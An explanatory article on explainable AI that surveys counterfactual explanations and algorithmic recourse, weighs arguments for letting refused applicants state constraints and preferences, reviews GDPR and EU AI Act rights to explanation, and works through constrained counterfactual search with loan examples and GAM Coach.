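# Letting users set constraints and give feedback on AI explanations

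## What a model explanation is, and who decides what it says

An explanation system is software that describes why a machine-learning model gave an output, or what would have changed that output. Lenders, hospitals, courts and employers use such models to help make decisions about individuals, and the people affected often want reasons. The research field that builds explanation systems is called explainable AI, or XAI. In most of these systems, developers set the formula that selects each explanation in advance. A smaller line of work lets the person receiving the explanation state what they can change, what they want to know, or which explanation suits them.

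### Two explanations of one refusal

Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan because a model predicted that they would not repay it. The model bases its predictions on features, which are individual inputs such as the applicant's income, age, occupation and loan amount. The applicant might receive one of two main kinds of explanation.

A feature attribution scores how much each feature contributed to the output. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a loan request, where the software reports the relative importance of the applicant's job, salary and age. The applicant might learn from these scores that their salary counted heavily against them and their age hardly at all, but not how much more they would have needed to earn to get the loan.

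A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input for which the model would have given a different output, usually a desired one. In the standard example, from *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), a bank refused a loan to an applicant with an annual income of £30,000 but would have offered it if the income had been £45,000. One refusal usually has many counterfactuals. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) describes an applicant who asked for $5,000 over two years and would have succeeded by asking for $4,500 over one year. The model does not determine which counterfactual an applicant should be given, so someone has to choose.

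### Recourse, and how developers compare explanations

Many applicants most urgently need to know what to do next. Recourse is a set of changes a person could make to turn an unfavourable automated decision into a favourable one. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a software engineer whose mortgage application fails. She may ask why the bank rejected her and what she can do to get the loan in future. A counterfactual answers the first question by describing a profile that would have succeeded. Answering the second requires identifying actions that lead to that profile, and actions have side effects. If she changes employer for a higher salary, she loses her years of service, which the model may count against her. Predicting such effects requires a causal model of how the features influence one another. The vast majority of the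 methods surveyed don't use one and answer only the first question.

Some authors use "recourse" more narrowly. *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* (2026) requires a recourse to leave fixed attributes alone, respect the causal links between features, and make only a few small changes.

Proximity is how small the change is, and sparsity is how few features it affects. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, compute proximity by adding up the absolute differences between the original and the changed input, and sparsity by counting the features that differ. A change can do better on one measure and worse on the other. A rise in income from £30,000 to £45,000 changes only one feature but increases it by half, while the smaller, shorter loan changes two features, one of them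 by only a tenth. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) notes this trade-off and favours sparsity on the ground that people find short explanations easier to understand. Proximity also depends on scale, because a developer has to decide how many pounds count for as much as one year before the software can add the two.

A counterfactual is plausible if the changed input resembles real cases. Giving a 25-year-old thirty years of work experience may well flip the model's output, but no such applicant exists. Liedeker and colleagues measure plausibility as the average distance from the changed input to its five nearest neighbours in the training data. A plausible result may still be out of reach for a particular person. Many people earn £45,000, for example, but a nurse on a fixed pay scale may have no way to reach that salary.

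Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does. A valid counterfactual is faithful in a narrow sense, because the model would return the other output for the changed input. Free-text explanations have no such guarantee. Ehsan and Riedl (2020), in *Human-centered Explainable AI*, trained one program to play the arcade game Frogger and another to give reasons for each move in everyday English. The second program learned from more than 2,000 explanations spoken aloud by 60 human players, so its sentences resembled what a person might say about the move. One version received only the part of the screen that the playing program used, while another received the whole screen, including things that had played no part in the move. Where the context allowed, participants preferred the more detailed reasons, which had more room for unfaithful content. Researchers also have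 no agreed way to measure faithfulness. Liedeker and colleagues point to a benchmark on which the common measures for feature attributions correlated only weakly and could rank the same methods in contradictory orders.

### System-centred and human-centred explanations

Developers select and judge a system-centred explanation by criteria they set themselves, such as the smallest change to the model's input. A human-centred explanation takes its content, form or tests from the needs and input of the people who receive it. The distinction applies separately to how a system generates explanations and to how researchers test them.

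The best-known system-centred way of generating a counterfactual is the method of Wachter and colleagues. As Delaney and colleagues set it out, the software searches for the changed input x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

(f(x′) − t)² + λ‖x − x′‖₁

Here x is the applicant's actual data, f(x′) is the model's score for the changed data, and t is the score that the applicant wants. The first term shrinks as the changed application gets closer to approval, the second shrinks as it gets closer to the original, and λ sets the balance between them. The calculation uses no information about the applicant other than x. Two people with identical data would get the same explanation even if one expected a promotion next month and the other was about to retire.

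Wachter and colleagues acknowledged that the smallest change needed to alter a decision may not be the most helpful one to know about, and that the choice might depend on a person's capabilities and on which features can change at all. They proposed offering several different counterfactuals, which gives the person more options without asking them anything. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, described a system that lets people adjust a counterfactual in dialogue, for instance by limiting the number and type of features that may appear in it. They took this approach partly because asking people is easier than modelling in advance what each of them knows and expects.

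Fixed criteria remain common. *RecourseBench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou et al., 2026) assembles 27 recourse methods for comparison and notes that developers optimise such methods for different and sometimes conflicting objectives, such as proximity, sparsity and robustness. The developer's choice of objective therefore shapes the explanation an applicant receives, whether or not anyone consults the applicant.

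The second sense of the distinction concerns testing. In the usual user test, researchers generate explanations with their software, show them to people, and record ratings or performance on a task. Delaney and colleagues call this system-centred because it treats participants as passive recipients of the software's output. A high rating is stronger evidence that people accept an explanation than that they would have chosen it, since they may not have been shown the one they wanted.

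Their alternative begins with people's own explanations. They took images that a neural network had misclassified, such as a handwritten 5 labelled as a 3, and asked participants to edit them to help the network label them correctly. Forty-two people edited handwritten digits, and five more edited simple doodles in a pilot. In the digit experiment, the researchers told one group to make the smallest possible changes and let the other make any changes they liked. They then ran four counterfactual methods on the same images and measured how close the human and machine versions were to the original, and how much they resembled the training data and typical members of the correct class. People made larger edits than the minimal ones that the standard formula is designed to find.

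By this standard, a test is not human-centred just because people rate the explanations. Liedeker and colleagues asked 167 participants to rate counterfactuals and found only weak correlations between the ratings and the usual computed measures. This is evidence against using those measures in place of human judgement, but the participants saw only counterfactuals that one fixed method had produced.

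A system can also be human-centred in one sense and system-centred in the other. The method in *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) lets users specify which features they are willing to change, but it is evaluated with computed measures such as validity, plausibility and similarity. Other researchers test methods of this kind with simulated users, which are programs that supply constraints or answers according to a rule. Delaney and colleagues did the reverse by judging methods that take no user input against a standard that people had drawn by hand.

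### How the field turned towards the recipient

Some expert systems of the 1970s, which worked from hand-written rules, could explain a diagnosis by listing the rules behind it. Research on explanation later slowed, then revived as developers turned to models whose workings nobody had written by hand.

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, objected that most of the revived field relied on researchers' own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. The experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what helps a layperson, a situation that Miller, borrowing a phrase, compared to "the inmates running the asylum". The paper drew on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and reported four main findings:

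- People ask why one thing happened instead of another. The refused applicant may be asking why the bank did not simply offer less, or why a colleague succeeded.
- People expect one or two causes, selected from a possibly endless number, and not a complete account.
- References to causes explain better than references to probabilities.
- Explanation is social. It is part of a conversation, and the person explaining adapts it to what they think the listener believes.

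*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) concluded that explanation systems should be interactive. Sokol and Flach observed in 2020 that researchers had begun to consider end users when designing and testing explanations, but had paid little attention to Miller's point about conversation. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) still describes static explanations as predominant.

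In 2020, Ehsan and Riedl introduced human-centred explainable AI, an approach built around the question "explainable to whom?" The engineer of a self-driving car and its passenger need different explanations, so a developer cannot say what a good explanation is before knowing who will receive it. The approach is broader than adding controls to an explanation. Ehsan and Riedl also wanted designers to examine the values they build into systems without noticing, and recommended participatory design, in which the people affected by a technology help to shape it.

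Advice on how to carry it out then accumulated quickly. Hughes, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Design Principles for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, reviewed 35 papers from before November 2023, extracted 330 design principles and sorted them under 43 codes. The largest group, 137 principles, concerned the explanation techniques themselves, while only 54 concerned human factors such as users' knowledge and biases. Hughes and colleagues define the field as "a design process to support users' understanding of an AI system" rather than a type of technique. An existing technique may work well if it suits the people and the setting, and a new algorithm is not human-centred just because it accepts user input.

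Little of this advice concerns control by the recipient. The review lists 15 principles under "Adaptable", which covers flexibility to the user's needs, and seven under "Controllable", which covers the user's ability to direct the system and keep their agency. Together they make up about one in fifteen of the principles. These figures show what researchers recommend rather than what works. Sorting the principles also involved judgement, and an independent second coder agreed with the first at a kappa of 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

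### Four things a user can have a say over

Designers can let users help decide what form an explanation takes, which true facts it includes, which changes it may propose, and how good the finished explanation is.

The form of an explanation is the easiest part to let users choose. The refused applicant might prefer a chart, a paragraph of text or a spoken answer. Zhang and colleagues describe a common division of explanations into visual, verbal and analytic types, with the analytic type consisting of numerical measures and data plots. Sokol and Flach caution that a choice of medium can make an explanation seem personalised while its content stays the same, and they consider control over content more important.

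Many true statements can be made about any one refusal, and the applicant can ask for the ones that matter to them, such as how much their salary counted. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* lists similar requests, including asking for more detail about one group of cases ("women over age 50") and adding or removing a feature from the explanation. Sokol and Flach suggest something similar for images. Explanation software often divides an image into patches of similar colour, and a user can merge some of them to find out how much a dog's ears or tail mattered to the classification. Choosing statements this way doesn't change whether they are true of the model, though a true statement can still mislead by what it omits.

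A counterfactual or a recourse proposes changes, and the applicant can supply limits and preferences that the bank often does not know. A hard constraint is a limit that the explanation may not break, such as "my income cannot rise by more than $4,000". A soft preference makes some explanations better than others without ruling any out. For example, the applicant would rather borrow less than wait a year, but would consider both. A proposal that breaks the income constraint is still accurate, because the model would have approved the applicant with the higher income, but it is of no use to the applicant.

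Finally, the applicant can respond to an explanation after the system has produced it, by accepting it, rating it, ranking it against another or disputing it. The closest match in the review by Hughes and colleagues is "User Scepticism", a code with eight principles about enabling people to question an explanation. The response may only be recorded as a complaint or as research data. It can also be used for preference elicitation, which means working out what a user prefers from their choices, rankings or ratings, and so influence the next explanation. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) includes a medical decision-support system, LearnWithME, whose users correct its verbal explanations by adding constraints. A user's approval of an explanation does not make the model's output right. Delaney and colleagues recount an experiment in which people followed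 a simulated insulin-advice app when its output was wrong, which is known as over-reliance.

### Feedback that changes the model

In all four cases the model doesn't change, so the applicant's refusal stands and the next person with the same data gets the same answer. A separate line of research uses explanations to collect feedback that changes the model. Teso and colleagues give explanatory debugging as its first example. EluciDebug, a program that sorts email, used this approach. It shows users which words led it to file a message under work or personal and how much each word counted, and users can then raise or lower those weights. Explanatory interactive learning extends the idea to other kinds of model. In ordinary active learning, a model presents examples and a person labels them, but *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018) points out that the person cannot see what the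 model has learned or how their answers affect it. In the explanatory version, the software also shows the reasons for its prediction, and the person can correct the reasons as well as the label. One method, CAIPI, turns these corrections into additional training data, while others add a term to the training objective so that the retrained model follows them. This suits people with authority over the model, such as the owner of an inbox or an expert checking a diagnostic tool, but a bank is unlikely to let a refused applicant lower the weight its model gives to income.

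## The arguments for and against giving users a say

A bank that won't let a refused applicant adjust its model could still let the applicant shape the explanation. The main argument for doing so is that the applicant knows things the bank doesn't. It has four premises:

1. Whether a change is possible for a person, and how much it would cost them, depends on facts missing from the model's data.
2. The person knows those facts.
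3. They can state them in a form the system can use.
4. The system can honour what they state without misdescribing the model.

If all four hold, a system that asks users about their constraints can propose changes that more people are able to make. The argument applies mainly to counterfactuals and recourse, because those propose changes. It gives little support for letting people choose between a chart and a paragraph.

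### Facts missing from the model's data

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) gives the fullest defence of the first premise. It distinguishes features from the actions that change them. If an explanation recommends a higher income, the applicant can ask for a raise, work more hours or change jobs, and the choice matters if the model also counts length of employment. As in the mortgage example, a new job would reset that count and could lead to a second refusal. Someone who waits for a pay review gains months of employment along with the raise, and may qualify with a smaller raise than the explanation recommended.

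The same change also costs different people different amounts. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, imagine a university that admits applicants when

0.5 × SAT/1500 + 0.5 × GPA/3 ≥ 1

Here SAT is a standardised test score and GPA is an average school grade between 0 and 4. A student with an SAT score of 1200 and a GPA of 3.0 reaches only 0.9, and could get in by adding 300 points to the SAT score or 0.6 to the GPA. If raising the GPA by 0.1 takes as much effort as gaining 10 SAT points, raising it by 0.6 takes as much effort as gaining 60, and the student should work on grades. If each 0.1 takes as much effort as 100 SAT points, the total is 600 and the student should retake the test. (Venkatasubramanian and Alfano state the first rate, but their total of 600 follows from the second.) An admissions file doesn't show the right rate for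 a particular student.

Some of the facts an AI system lacks are limits on what the user can change. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that recommends an applicant lower their monthly spending, without knowing that the spending is medical bills from a recent illness.

A lender could try to fill these gaps without asking anyone. It could estimate how hard each change is from the average across its customers, but Venkatasubramanian and Alfano object that averages favour the majority over people in unusual circumstances. It could also collect details of an applicant's health, family and plans, many of which it could infer from social media. These would improve the recommendation, but Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the lender would have to invade people's privacy,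 which is part of their autonomy, in order to respect their choices.

Asking applicants about their constraints is less intrusive, since they can say that their spending cannot fall without saying why. But they are still giving information to an organisation with its own interests. Lenders, unlike lawyers, generally have no duty to use what clients tell them in the clients' interest.

These objections do not refute the first premise, although its support comes entirely from constructed cases. These cases show that missing facts can change the best advice, but not how often they do.

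### Knowing one's circumstances and putting them into words

People usually know more about their own lives than a lender does, but they may not know which facts matter. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) compare them to a patient with an unexplained headache who can tell a physician about changes in lifestyle but cannot say which is relevant. Their main case is Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whose rejection on the basis of personality tests led to a discrimination lawsuit. Behm knew his diagnosis but may not have realised that it had any bearing on the test. Similarly, a loan applicant who doesn't know that length of employment counts won't think to mention a planned change of job.

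The difficulty is smaller for recourse than for challenging a decision. Huang and Grote accept that laypeople find it easier to judge changes to their own lives than to recognise evidence of an error. The applicant with medical bills can see without expertise that a proposed spending cut is impossible. The second premise is therefore strongest when a system shows a concrete proposal and asks whether the person could carry it out, and weakest when it gives them an empty text box to fill in.

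The third premise has drawn more criticism. Barocas and colleagues doubt that people can articulate every constraint that affects them. De Toni and colleagues argue that people can rarely express preferences as numbers, whether as a cost for each action or as a limit. Greco, Karolczak and colleagues (2026), in *PREF-XAI*, make a similar claim about a different kind of explanation, if-then rules that match a model's output. Users may prefer short rules or rules that mention particular features, but asking them to weight each criterion demands too much. Both papers take the claim from earlier work on decision-making and do not test it on people receiving explanations.

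Users also probably know some of their constraints and preferences better than others. An applicant may well know that their income cannot rise by more than $4,000, because their employer has a fixed pay scale. But few people could say how many dollars of extra income are as hard to obtain as waiting a year, which is the kind of number a cost formula needs.

Both papers propose having users compare options instead. De Toni and colleagues' system shows a few plans, typically two to four, and the user picks one. Greco and colleagues have the user rank a handful of rules. Both systems infer the weights from the user's answers.

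Comparisons make the third premise much more credible for soft preferences. They are less suited to hard constraints, because a choice shows only which of the available options a person likes best. If every plan offered involves lower spending, the applicant with medical bills has to pick one, and the software may infer that the cut is acceptable. Such a system needs to accept "none of these" as an answer.

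Questions about one feature at a time can mislead as well. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano note that a person might be able to study for a master's degree or work overtime to pay off debt, but not both at once. A form with a separate question for each would record both as possible.

### Honouring the answers without misdescribing the model

A constraint narrows the set of counterfactuals a system may show without making any of them false, but what the system leaves out can mislead. Barocas and colleagues warn that explanations built around changeable features can hide that a decision depended largely on something fixed, such as race, and can leave people believing that they controlled the outcome. When applicants ask to see only what they can change, the system is more likely to leave out the fixed feature.

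One answer is to let applicants shape only the proposals for reversing a decision, not the reasons given for it. US credit law already requires lenders to give applicants the principal reasons for a refusal, in practice no more than four, and forbids them to omit any principal reason. But the law requires little detail. Its official interpretation allows a lender to cite "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short.

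An accurate counterfactual can also go out of date, because lenders retrain their models. An applicant who spends a year following advice may then face a different model. Wachter and colleagues proposed that the law treat a counterfactual as a promise that the lender must keep even if the model has changed. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano suggest giving each recommendation an expiry date and honouring it until then. Such a guarantee matters more when users can set constraints, because an applicant who rules out the quick changes will need longer to follow the advice.

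These two additions make the fourth premise defensible, because without them each proposal may be accurate when it is made while the explanation as a whole gives a false impression.

### Showing a menu instead of asking

A rival proposal, from Wachter and colleagues, is to show the applicant a varied set of counterfactuals. This does not rely on the third premise, because the applicant only has to recognise an option that suits them. They don't have to enter any numbers or give private information, and they can act on a reason they would rather not disclose.

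De Toni and colleagues object that a set of plans produced without regard to the user may contain none that the user can easily carry out, and that people can properly compare only a few alternatives at a time. A longer list is more likely to include an easy plan but is harder to compare. Suppose each plan changes two features out of ten. There are 45 possible pairs, and an applicant who can change only two features can use just one of them. A list of five plans will probably miss that pair, whereas a search limited to those two features will find a workable plan if one exists. Greco and colleagues add that explanations offering several views leave users to evaluate those views themselves.

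Menus therefore work fairly well for people in common circumstances, and asking users matters most for people in unusual ones. Developers can also combine the two. Barocas and colleagues describe starting with a diverse set of options and letting people explore from there, and the system from De Toni's group in effect offers a short menu that changes after each choice.

Long menus of counterfactuals and free exploration both expose the model, because each counterfactual reveals a little about where the boundary between approval and refusal lies. Someone with enough counterfactuals could reconstruct that boundary, so companies that want to protect a model, or fear that applicants will game it, have a reason to restrict both approaches.

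### Autonomy and the power to choose

Some arguments for giving users a say don't depend on it leading to better recommendations. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano begin with long-term planning. Someone may take a training course to earn a certificate, use the certificate to get a second job, and save the wages for a holiday in Hawaii. A refusal at any step prevents all the later ones, so people can reasonably make such plans only if they expect to be able to fix a step that fails.

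Following the philosopher Philip Pettit, they class recourse as a "modally robust" good, one that delivers a benefit across many possible situations. Pettit's example is friendship, because a friend would still favour you if circumstances changed. They reach the same conclusion from the Kantian view that human dignity lies in choosing one's own goals and directing one's own life.

This is a good argument for giving people a route to a better decision. To show that they should also help choose the route, it needs the further premise that a route someone cannot take doesn't help them plan. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano do conclude that software designers should not decide alone which changes count as possible. But their first remedy is a panel of affected people and experts, and they recommend tailoring to the individual mainly where the system already knows a great deal about that person.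 Otherwise, they would offer several options.

Barocas and colleagues' discussion of power offers a more direct argument for individual control. Explaining a decision involves many choices, and whoever makes them can do so in their own interest. For example, a counterfactual explanation for a loan has to target some interest rate. The lender might pick the rate it considers right for the applicant, or the one that earns it the most. A borrower who wants only a cheap loan may then learn how to qualify for an expensive one, and never find out that a cheaper one was within reach. Letting the borrower name the rate takes that choice away from the lender. This argument would hold even if the lender had complete data.

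### When the refusal itself is wrong

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, define contestability as the complement of recourse. A loan applicant who seeks recourse accepts the bank's prediction that they would not have repaid, and wants to change both that fact and the decision, while one who contests the decision maintains that they would have repaid. A student wrongly accused of cheating has nothing to change, and asking what she could do differently presumes her guilt.

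Under this definition, a decision is contestable if it departs from one of two standards. Let y be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not. The normatively correct decision is to approve exactly when y is 1. Since nobody can observe y in advance, the bank chooses a threshold τ, and the epistemically correct decision is to approve when p(x), the true probability of repayment given the applicant's features x, is above τ. The actual decision uses a model's estimate of p(x) and the bank's record of x, either of which may be wrong.

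A counterfactual is weak evidence of such a departure. Suppose it shows that an almost identical applicant would have succeeded, and suppose that people so alike ought to get the same decision. The model has then made a mistake about one of the two, but possibly about the other one. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that counterfactuals and two other common types of explanation can, at best, reveal an error somewhere near the applicant. They recommend three other kinds of evidence:

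- Incorrect records. The applicant proves that the bank held wrong information, and the model approves them once someone corrects it.
- Disagreement between equally good models. If developers trained 100 models by the same process and 30 would approve the applicant, at least 30 of them are wrong about this person, whichever decision is correct.
- Facts the model never considered. The accused student might produce dated drafts of her essay.

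Huang and Grote see more use in counterfactuals, partly because they require a counterfactual to provide only enough evidence to trigger a review, and partly because they consider discrimination, which Freiesleben's group sets aside. A rejected candidate who learns that he would have been hired if he were white has grounds for a review, even if one more year of experience would also have got him the job. But recourse systems exclude features like race because nobody can act on them, so a candidate who could specify only feasible changes would never see that counterfactual.

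The objection therefore applies to one way of giving users a say, in which they tell the system only what they can change. Huang and Grote would let people ask the model their own what-if questions, a limited number of times and with a case worker's help. Freiesleben's group also recommends such limited access.

An easier safeguard is to show applicants the data the bank holds about them, since a counterfactual will expose an incorrect record only by luck. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano suggest a notice that describes a profile that would have succeeded and tells applicants to appeal if they already fit it, or otherwise to make the changes by a stated date.

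### Who does the work

Stating constraints takes time and effort from someone the institution has just refused. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano raise a version of this objection against their own proposal. Recourse gives individuals another task, and the people who need it most often are likely to have the least time, energy and money. It can also encourage self-blame. If a would-be pilot can qualify only by having risky eye surgery, recommending the surgery implies that anyone who declines it is to blame for not qualifying. Asking for constraints could make this worse, because applicants whose constraints rule out every option may blame their own answers.

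Supporters of recourse reply that it already exists, but access to it is very unequal. The wealthy pay lawyers to get parking tickets cancelled, and the well-connected use their connections to get jobs. A system that offered recourse to everyone would spread this advantage more evenly. That is a good reason to offer recourse, but it doesn't justify making applicants do the work of fitting it to their lives.

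Several of their proposals reduce that work. Their panel could exclude changes that few people can make, and a relative or court-appointed representative could act for someone who is ill. They would also limit how demanding the changes can be, and the system would report that no reasonable route exists when a case exceeds that limit. An institution that counted these cases would learn where it needs to change its rules rather than expect applicants to change. The case workers that Huang and Grote propose would also save applicants effort, though they acknowledge a drawback.

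None of these measures can supply every fact about an individual, so institutions will still need to ask applicants some questions. These questions are optional help if applicants who don't answer still receive a sound explanation. But if the default explanation is poor because the institution expects applicants to fix it, the objection that the questions are a burden holds.

### What European law requires

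The legal argument for user control rests mainly on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 15(1)(h) entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". If such a decision is based on a contract or consent, Article 22(3) also gives them the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

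The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted the first of these provisions in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. Yet the information the agency gave her indicated very good credit standing. The Court held that she could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough. The Austrian court could, however, accept information on how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

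These requirements concern what the recipient can understand. The judgment does not oblige a company to ask which changes a person could make or which variations they want to test. The Court noted that the Dutch and Portuguese versions of "meaningful" are closer to "useful", and it treated the different senses as complementary. That gives some support to explanations that suit the recipient, but the company still chooses them. Article 22(3) gives people a say over the decision, but not over its explanation.

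Freiesleben and colleagues read the GDPR more broadly, arguing that the right to express a point of view supports letting people submit new facts, and that the right to an explanation may include trying out alternative inputs. The second reading is possible because the Court held that the main purpose of the explanation is to let people exercise their Article 22(3) rights effectively, but the Court did not hold that the right includes trying out alternative inputs.

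By the same reasoning, user control cannot replace every kind of explanation. A bank that answered an applicant's request with only a feasible plan for next year would not have explained how it used the applicant's data.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds another right to explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk systems, including most credit scoring, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR provisions, Article 86 also covers decisions that are not fully automated, but it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. It too calls for an explanation that people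 can understand, and gives them no control over its content.

The Article's application date has become less clear. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte explains in *Digital Omnibus AI* that the general date of 2 August 2026 still stands after the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that postponed particular obligations. Another firm, Cuatrecasas, reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the right appears to have applied since August 2026. But Article 6, which determines which systems count as high-risk, is in the postponed part of Chapter III, and a lender could argue that nobody can rely on Article 86 until Article 6 applies.

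## How stated limits enter the search for an explanation

A statement such as "my income cannot rise by more than $4,000" helps an applicant only if the software that looks for a counterfactual can use it. Most such software solves some version of the problem that Wachter and colleagues set out. With x for the applicant's data, z for the changed version and f for the model, the task is to:

minimise distance(z, x), subject to f(z) = the wanted outcome

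The applicant's input can change this problem in two ways. A hard constraint reduces the set of z the software may consider, while a soft preference usually changes how it measures the distance to each z.

### The search with no user input

Suppose a lender scores applications with the following formula, where income and loan are in thousands of dollars:

score = 0.05 × income − 0.10 × loan − 1.0 × P

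P is 1 if the applicant lives in a postcode that the lender has flagged, and 0 otherwise. The lender approves any application that scores 0 or more. An applicant from a flagged postcode who earns $50,000 and asks for $20,000 scores 2.5 − 2.0 − 1.0 = −0.5, so the lender refuses. The software treats the postcode as fixed and searches over income and loan amount. Fixing the postcode can hide its part in the refusal.

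To compare changes in income and loan size, the software needs a common unit. Let one unit of distance be $10,000 of income or $4,000 of loan. Raising income by one unit adds 0.5 to the score, while reducing the loan by one unit adds 0.4. The nearest plan is therefore to earn $10,000 more, a distance of 1.0. Borrowing $5,000 less would also work, but is a distance of 1.25.

The changes that a search proposes depend on how it scales each feature. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by its median absolute deviation, which is the distance from the median within which half the population lies. They illustrated this with a neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. For one student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, the software searched for changes that would give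 an average prediction. When it added up squared differences without adjusting for scale, it proposed an impossible grade average of 8.4 and an exam score of 20.6, because grade averages are small numbers and even a large change in them added little to the total. When it used absolute differences divided by the median absolute deviation, it kept the grade average at 2.7 and proposed an exam score of 34.9.

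Squaring the distances penalises one large change more than two moderate ones, so the nearest plan in the loan example would be to earn about $6,100 more and borrow about $1,950 less. Adding up absolute distances tends to concentrate the change in fewer features.

Even this basic search needs some hard limits. The law school data recorded race as 0 or 1, but the first run produced values such as 0.3 and −1.0. Wachter and colleagues then ran the search with race fixed at 0 and again with it fixed at 1, and kept the result closer to the original case. Developers can set such limits themselves because the limits are the same for everyone.

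### Locks, ranges, caps and difficulty

An applicant can restrict the search by locking a feature, giving a range for it, or capping the number of features that may change. They can also say that some changes are harder than others, which the software treats as a multiplier on the distance. The same applicant would get these plans from the lender:

| What the applicant states | Nearest plan | Cost |
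|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Income +$10,000 | 1.00 |
| Income cannot change | Loan −$5,000 | 1.25 |
| Income can rise by at most $4,000 | Income +$4,000, loan −$3,000 | 1.15 |
| Income can rise by at most $4,000, and only one feature may change | Loan −$5,000 | 1.25 |
| Income is twice as hard to change | Loan −$5,000 | 1.25 |
| Income can rise by at most $4,000, and the loan must stay at $18,000 or more | None | – |

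A hard limit can only remove plans, so the nearest one left is never closer than before. A method that respects users' limits will therefore tend to look worse when researchers compare methods by proximity. But the plan at distance 1.15 is better for this applicant than the one at distance 1.0, which they cannot carry out.

Multipliers have less predictable effects. Marking income as twice as hard to change raises the difficulty of earning $10,000 more from 1.0 to 2.0, so the smaller loan, at 1.25, becomes the nearest plan. Any multiplier above 1.25 would give the same plan, so 10 has the same effect as 2. Because only the ratio between features matters, an applicant who marks everything as very hard will get the same plan as one who marks nothing.

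A multiplier also never rules anything out. Suppose the applicant marks income as ten times as hard to change and requires a loan of at least $18,000. The software still returns a plan to borrow $2,000 less and earn $6,000 more. If the applicant meant that they could not earn more, they needed to lock income or set a range for it.

### Turning the search into yes-or-no choices

*GAM Coach* (Wang, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2023) puts all of these controls into a web tool for people affected by a model's decisions. It works with generalised additive models, which add up a separate score for each feature and, in the version used here, for some pairs of features. The model divides each continuous feature into bins, such as incomes from $54,000 to $57,000, and gives every value in a bin the same score. The search therefore needs to consider only the value in each bin closest to the applicant's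 current value.

The software creates a variable v for each bin, which equals 1 if the plan moves the applicant into that bin and 0 if it does not. Each move has a cost d, which is its distance, and a gain g, which is what it adds to the score. If S is the applicant's current score, and pairs of features are left aside, the problem becomes:

minimise the sum of d × v, subject to the sum of g × v being at least −S, with at most one v equal to 1 for each feature

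For pairs, the tool adds variables that equal 1 only when the plan uses both bins. The result is an integer linear program, a kind of problem for which standard solvers can find the best answer or establish that there is none. With just five possible moves, the loan example looks like this:

| Move | Cost d | Gain g |
|---|---|---|
| Income to $54,000 | 0.40 | 0.2 |
| Income to $60,000 | 1.00 | 0.5 |
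| Loan to $18,000 | 0.50 | 0.2 |
| Loan to $17,000 | 0.75 | 0.3 |
| Loan to $15,000 | 1.25 | 0.5 |

The applicant needs a total gain of 0.5, and with no limits the easiest way to get it is an income of $60,000. If income can't go above $54,000, the software deletes that row, and the easiest remaining combination is an income of $54,000 and a loan of $17,000. A cap of one change adds the rule that all the variables sum to at most 1, which leaves only the $15,000 loan. If the applicant instead refuses to borrow less than $18,000, the software also deletes the last two rows, and the remaining moves gain only 0.4.

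Users of GAM Coach rate how hard a feature is to change by choosing a face and a label. The tool multiplies the cost of changing the feature by 0.1 for "very easy", 0.5 for "easy", 1 for "neutral", 2 for "hard" and 10 for "very hard". If the user chooses "impossible", it deletes the feature's variables. "Impossible" therefore rules out a change that "very hard" only penalises, although the two labels are next to each other on the scale. The designers chose the multipliers, and a user who clicks "hard" has not said that the change is exactly twice as hard as a neutral one.

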